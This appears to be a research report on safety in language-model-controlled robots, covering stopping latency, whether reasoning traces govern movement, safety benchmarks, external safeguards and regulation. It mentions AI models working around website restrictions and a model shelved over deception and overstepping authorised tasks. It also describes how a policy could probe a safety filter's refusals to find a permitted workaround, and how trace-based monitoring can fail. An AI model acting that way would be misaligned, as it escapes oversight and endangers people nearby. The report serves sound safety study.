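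A fast policy that works under a slow planner gets new images during the movement, but it will stop for a person's hand only if its training prepared it to. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey, lists other software, called VLASH, that compensates for the delay by giving the policy a prediction of the robot's state when the action will start. This corrects for the arm's movement during the delay, but not for the person's.

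Engineers can calculate how far away a person must be when a machine begins to react. A simplified version of the usual formula is

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B

Here v_h is the person's walking speed, normally taken as 1.6 metres a second, and v_r is the robot's speed towards the person. T_r is the time the system needs to detect the person and send a stop command, T_s is the time the robot then takes to halt, and B is the distance it covers while braking. The full formula adds margins for measurement error and for how far a hand can reach in before the sensor detects it.

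Suppose a robot moves at 1 metre a second and brakes to a halt in 0.3 seconds, over 15 cm. If a laser scanner triggers the stop within 0.1 seconds, S is 0.89 m. If the stop signal comes from a model that takes one second, S is 3.2 m, more than the width of many kitchens. If the model takes 18.3 seconds and the robot keeps moving while it waits, S is 48 m. The stop signal therefore has to come from a sensor and a circuit that work without the model.

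Faster planners weaken this argument but don't remove it. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and lets it resume once the area is clear. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes a similar ability in the company's models as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Before resuming, the robot also needs a new plan based on new images, because the person may have moved the carrot.

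A model can still prevent harm that a scanner can't. The scanner can detect a leg in the wrong place, but not that the robot is about to leave a knife at the edge of a table where a child is playing. To prevent that, the model has to think ahead, and it usually has time to do so.

### Does the trace govern the movement?

Developers often present reasoning traces as a safety feature. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* describes explicit reasoning about safety violations as part of a multi-layered safety mechanism, and Google DeepMind says that thinking makes the model's decisions more transparent. But a supervisor can rely on a trace such as "keep away from the child" to control a robot's arm only if changing the text would change the arm's movement.

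One way to find out is to edit the trace. When people corrected the reasoning of Zawalski and colleagues' robot, it succeeded far more often, so the corrections clearly influenced the arm. But they were meant to help, and the researchers measured success, not how far the arm's path changed. The result doesn't show what the robot would do if someone put a false sentence in its reasoning.

Another way is to cut the connection between the trace and the action, as Lu and colleagues did in TacitVLA. Its action expert had no access to the current trace, yet it did about as well as a version that used one. If TacitVLA's trace contains "yield to the cyclist", that sentence cannot affect the steering at that moment. It may still be accurate, because the same network learned to write traces and to support the driving from the same images.

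In the Li Auto experiments by Lin and colleagues, two of the models chose directions less well when they wrote text first. This suggests that a trace written before the model acts influences its driving and can make it worse.

The order of writing also matters for GPT-6 Astra. In the RoboDojo study, the format of its movement commands puts the target positions before the explanatory note. If the model fills in the fields in that order, it writes the numbers before the reason. Hidden reasoning comes before both, but the researchers can't read it. Zhang and colleagues say that the notes don't establish the internal mechanism, and that the model might have recovered from its mistakes without writing down a diagnosis.

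A more decisive experiment would insert false sentences into a driving model's reasoning trace. Researchers could show the model an empty road, add "a pedestrian is crossing" to the trace and measure how hard the car brakes. They could then show it a real pedestrian and add "the road is clear". If neither sentence changed the car's path much, the trace would be useless as a means of control, though the model's own traces might still describe the scene fairly well.

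Until such tests are common, people who monitor traces have good reason to stop the robot when the text describes a dangerous plan, since a false alarm does little harm. But they should treat a safe plan as only weak evidence that the movement will be safe.

People also can't read fast enough to supervise this way. An embodied chain-of-thought trace takes roughly a minute to read, and a well-equipped robot produces one every second. A program could keep up, but some of the remedies for delay skip the trace when the robot acts, so the program would have nothing to read.

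Monitors can use evidence other than the model's written reasoning. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes one method that predicts imminent failures from a VLA's internal activations. Another method, SAFE-SMART, checks the robot's movement. It translates safety requirements from ordinary language into formulas about how measurements change over time. For example, "always keep the gripper at least 10 cm from a person" becomes a check that subtracts 10 cm from the smallest distance measured during the run. If the gripper's closest approach is 14 cm, the result is +4 cm and the run passes. If it is 7 cm, the result is −3 cm and the run fails, regardless of the model's stated reasons.

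### Unwanted means

A more resourceful policy might smash the jar to get the carrot out. Most of the evidence that capable models achieve goals in unwanted ways comes from software. In the clearest cases, Claude models worked around restrictions on real websites.

In a second case, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

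The developer found the problem serious enough to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. That decision is not direct evidence of how the arms in the robot studies behaved, because those studies used GPT-6 Astra. It also does not show that longer reasoning caused the problem.

The evidence from robots is thin. When GPT-6 Astra wrote programs to play a simulated piano, the rules barred it from using the network, the simulator's source code or the reference solution, any of which might have offered a shortcut to a high score. Zhang and colleagues audited 201 shell commands across three runs and found no violations. This is mildly reassuring, especially because no system-level sandbox enforced the rules. But the model was only writing code, so the result doesn't show whether a model controlling a robot arm would take a forbidden route that was physically shorter.

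Many robot benchmarks check only the outcome, so they can miss unwanted behavior along the way. If the test is whether the carrot ends up on the plate, a policy can break a jar in the process and still pass. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) keeps the original success score and afterwards checks the recorded movements against eight kinds of safety constraint, covering contact with the surroundings, the handling of objects and the robot's own motion. It then reports how often a policy succeeded unsafely and how severe the violations were. Its thresholds apply to simulators and are not certification limits for real machines.

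An unsafe success can come from a clumsy arm knocking something over as well as from a bad plan. So far, clumsiness explains far more. In Du and colleagues' analysis, GPT-6 Astra's failed actions almost never came from choosing the wrong object or order. Unwanted plans could still matter, even with imprecise robots. These benchmarks give a model few restrictions to get round, so even a model inclined to violate restrictions would probably commit few violations. Direct control also puts the same kind of general-purpose model in charge of the arm as in charge of a browser, and better cameras and interfaces are already making the arm more precise.

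Some safety software could make the problem worse. *Towards Agentic Robots* lists two systems, Safety Chip and RoboSafe, that check a proposed action against rules, block it if it breaks one, and can ask the model for another. This works as a filter for a simple policy, but each refusal also gives a resourceful policy a clue to what the filter will accept. If a rule keeps the gripper out of the space above a stove, the model might use a long spoon to push the pan without breaking the rule. Calling a person after two or three refusals would reduce this risk.

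A direct test would be easy to build. Researchers could mark off part of a table with tape, tell the model to keep out, and place the object so that the allowed route is long and awkward. They could vary the reasoning effort and count how often the arm, or anything it holds, crosses the tape. Repeating the trials with the shorter route left open would show how much of the crossing was due to clumsiness.

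### Right goal, unsafe movement

The strongest evidence that understanding a task doesn't make a model cautious comes from real hardware. Zhang and colleagues began testing GPT-6 Astra on physical arms with RoboDojo's official procedure, but halted the tests because the model repeatedly issued physically unreasonable or unsafe actions, some of which damaged equipment. Nobody was hurt. They kept 33 trials, covering 12 tasks on three types of arm, and only one, a bowl-stacking trial, was a full success. The model seemed to them to interpret the tasks more reliably than it carried them out safely.

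On two other robots, operators noted that when something was moving, Astra sometimes described a correction too late to carry it out, so even a correct description could fail to prevent a collision.

These trials are a selected sample, so they can't give an accident rate. The GPT-GEAR study describes similar events in more detail. When a real robot had to swap fruit and vegetables on a shelf, it knocked the shelf over. When it had to pick up a mango, it sometimes lowered the gripper before finding a clear approach, and the arm ran into a peach. At other times it tried to grip the mango lengthwise, which was impossible. In simulation, a robot knocked over a vase while carrying a mango. Zhou and colleagues point out that their controller rejects commands that violate joint limits, but this doesn't guarantee a collision-free path or a safe grasp.

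The interface may have contributed to the accidents. A model that sends target positions without a full map of the obstacles will hit things more often than one with a good motion planner. Neither study varied the reasoning effort on real robots, so we can't tell whether more reasoning would have prevented the accidents.

Policies trained on robot data have dangerous failures too. In RoboColosseum's Fine-tune Track, operators could end a trial that risked damaging the robot or the objects around it. After one trial, they stopped testing LingBot-VLA v2 on putting a cup in a drawer, and after nine trials, they stopped testing GR00T N1.7 on taking a bowl out of a microwave. G0.5 succeeded every time at both tasks after training on the same demonstrations. LingBot-VLA v2 succeeded in 96% of its microwave trials despite its failure with the drawer, so a policy's success on one task is poor evidence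 that it will be safe on another.

Nguyen and colleagues counted the stopped trials as failures, so a policy that does nothing and one that nearly breaks the microwave can both have a success rate of 0%. Anyone choosing a robot would therefore want to know why the trials failed, as well as the success rate.

How cautious a robot should be also depends on the obstacle. A robot that passes a cardboard box at 20 cm should give a toddler more room and slow down. *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation* (2026) changes the type of obstacle while keeping the layout the same, and measures whether the robot's distance and speed follow the expected order of caution. Policies built on vision-language models and VLAs did not consistently adjust their movement to the obstacle, even though the models may well have learned that toddlers are fragile.

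### What models know about physical danger

The ASIMOV benchmarks test the knowledge separately. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0. The first of its three parts contains 319 written scenarios based on hospital injury reports, such as a three-year-old with one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. The model has to name the likely injury and its severity, and say how a proposed action would affect the risk. The second part contains 287 short generated videos in which a safe scene becomes unsafe.

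The third part has 164 images, each with a statement of the robot's limits. For example, a robot can lift 10 kg with one arm, must use both arms for objects of 10 to 20 kg, and can't lift anything heavier. The model has to point to the objects that fit these limits. It violates a constraint if any of its points lands on a forbidden object.

The results got worse as the tests came closer to physical action. The leading models of September 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1) identified the likely injury from text 92.3% of the time on average. The best score for judging the effect of an action was 74%. GPT-5's accuracy at recognising risks was 40% lower on video than on text, and Claude Opus 4.1's was 27% lower. On the images, the best model violated the constraints 38.6% of the time and the worst 75%. Models made the most mistakes about what their grippers could hold, the kind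 of error the arm in the GPT-GEAR study made with the mango.

For each video, the models also had to name the last moment when a humanoid robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within half a second in 56% of videos, but its average error was 0.75 seconds, long enough for a person to walk 1.2 metres. The test used recorded scenes, and a real robot would also need time to make the judgement and act on it.

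Jindal and colleagues found that more thinking improved compliance with the constraints in every model they tested, including the smaller and faster ones. They also trained models to reason about a robot's limits before answering, and these models outperformed all the leading ones on safety understanding. This is the best evidence that longer reasoning can make a robot safer, and it is stronger than an impression from a few videos because each model answered the same questions with different amounts of thinking.

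These tests measured only the models' answers, with no robot arm moving, and the navigation results suggest that a correct answer may not change how a robot moves. Reasoning longer also takes more time, which matters most for models that must respond quickly. A robot that watches continuously for danger needs a small, fast model, and small models generally scored lower. GPT-5-mini, for example, was 20% less accurate than GPT-5 at identifying the likely injury.

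The latest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, appeared in July 2026 and more closely matches the job of a planner that supervises a VLA. Parada writes that it measures whether the planner refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when uncertain. Hansen and Xu report significant gains for Gemini Robotics ER 2 on two other tests, which cover following safety instructions and detecting people nearby.

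ASIMOV-Agentic evaluates a model under test conditions. It doesn't certify the whole system or determine what a particular robot may do at a particular site, so even a perfect score would not show that a robot was safe in a given kitchen. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, calls the benchmark necessary but insufficient for this reason.

### Safeguards outside the model

After their hardware tests, Zhang and colleagues called for independent safety checks and stopping mechanisms, so that a robot's safety doesn't depend on the model alone. The most useful ones keep working when the model is slow, wrong or disconnected.

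| Safeguard | What it limits | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Force and speed limits | How hard the arm hits or presses | A knife or hot soup can injure someone at low force |
| Separate stop circuit | How long the arm moves after a sensor or button triggers it | The robot drops what it is holding, or the sensor has a blind spot |
| Workspace limits | Where the arm can go | The arm pushes or drops something beyond the boundary |
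| Human confirmation | Which actions can begin | The person answers wrongly or approves without looking |

Speed limits work because the energy of a moving arm depends on the square of its speed. An arm with an effective mass of 5 kg carries 2.5 joules at 1 metre a second and about 0.16 joules, a sixteenth as much, at a quarter of that speed. Force limits take effect after contact. Sensors in the joints detect unexpected resistance, and the controller stops the arm or makes it give way. The safe limit depends on the part of the body, since a push that a thigh can take may injure a face.

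A separate stop circuit connects a button, light curtain or laser scanner to the motors and brakes without passing through the model or its computer. Some stops cut the power at once, while others first slow the arm down under control, which is gentler when it is carrying a full pan. The design also has to let people free a hand that the stopped arm has trapped. Engineers rate such safety functions by how often they fail dangerously. One common rating, performance level d, requires an average of less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. ASIMOV's violation rates measure something else, but they are far too high for the model to replace the circuit.

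Workspace limits can be as simple as a range for each coordinate. The RoboDojo interface, for example, accepts only gripper heights between 0.7 and 1.565 m. But a limit on the gripper's position doesn't constrain the elbow or a 30 cm spoon the gripper is holding. Some systems instead use camera images to identify regions to avoid. These systems can adapt to a new room, but they can fail when the model's own vision fails.

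Human confirmation suits actions that can't be undone and can wait, such as switching on an oven. The robot should hold a safe position while it waits, and it should not act if nobody answers. Remote helpers can give wrong replies, and many machines can ask for help at once, as happened with Waymo's cars. Confirmation also loses its value if the robot asks about trivial actions, such as picking up a spoon, because people stop reading the questions.

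Google DeepMind compares its safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but an accident happens only if the holes line up. Layered safeguards work best when they fail for different reasons. Suppose a planner misses a person once in 100 encounters and a scanner misses one once in 10,000. If the failures are independent, both miss the person once in a million encounters. If both depend on the same dirty camera, the combined rate could be close to one in 10,000. A second language model that checks the first may also miss the same things.

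Attackers can use text or images to mislead the model that controls a robot, which is another reason for independent safety layers. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* covers research on such attacks. A speed limit in the motor controller applies regardless of the text or images the model receives.

### What the rules require

The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218:2025, which replaced the 2011 edition in February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself. Part 2 covers the complete application, including the gripper, the objects and the surroundings, because an arm that is safe holding a sponge may not be safe holding a knife. The new edition states more explicitly how reliable each safety function must be. It also includes earlier guidance on people and robots sharing a space, and adds cybersecurity requirements where a breach could affect safety.

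For shared spaces, the methods in ISO 10218 include keeping a protective distance, as in the calculation above, and limiting the force of any contact. A robot steered manually at reduced speed can move at no more than 250 mm a second. These requirements apply whether or not the robot's policy outputs action tokens. ISO 10218 doesn't cover household robots, and a separate standard, ISO 13482, covers personal care robots.

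Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, but the EU Machinery Regulation is binding. It entered into force in July 2023 and applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006. As of early December 2026, the directive still governs new machines.

Under the regulation, the control systems of machines with "self-evolving behaviour" and some autonomy must not cause actions beyond the machine's defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. Software that performs a safety function must record data on its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep the data for a year. A reasoning trace alone might be a poor record of these decisions, since it may not be what caused the movement.

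An independent body must assess a machine-learning system before sale if the system has self-evolving behaviour and performs a safety function. It is less clear whether a policy whose weights stay fixed after training counts as self-evolving. This requirement, along with the delay from longer reasoning, gives manufacturers a practical reason to keep the emergency stop out of the learned model.

For its smaller VLA, Google DeepMind recommends a similar division of labour, in which a reasoning model looks for dangers that depend on meaning, low-level controllers handle collisions, balance and force, and the hardware has its own safety functions. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the documentation for the planner, is stricter about use and rules out safety-critical work, including healthcare, transport and other areas where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably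 cause injury or property damage. Read strictly, this could exclude ordinary household tasks such as carrying a kettle.
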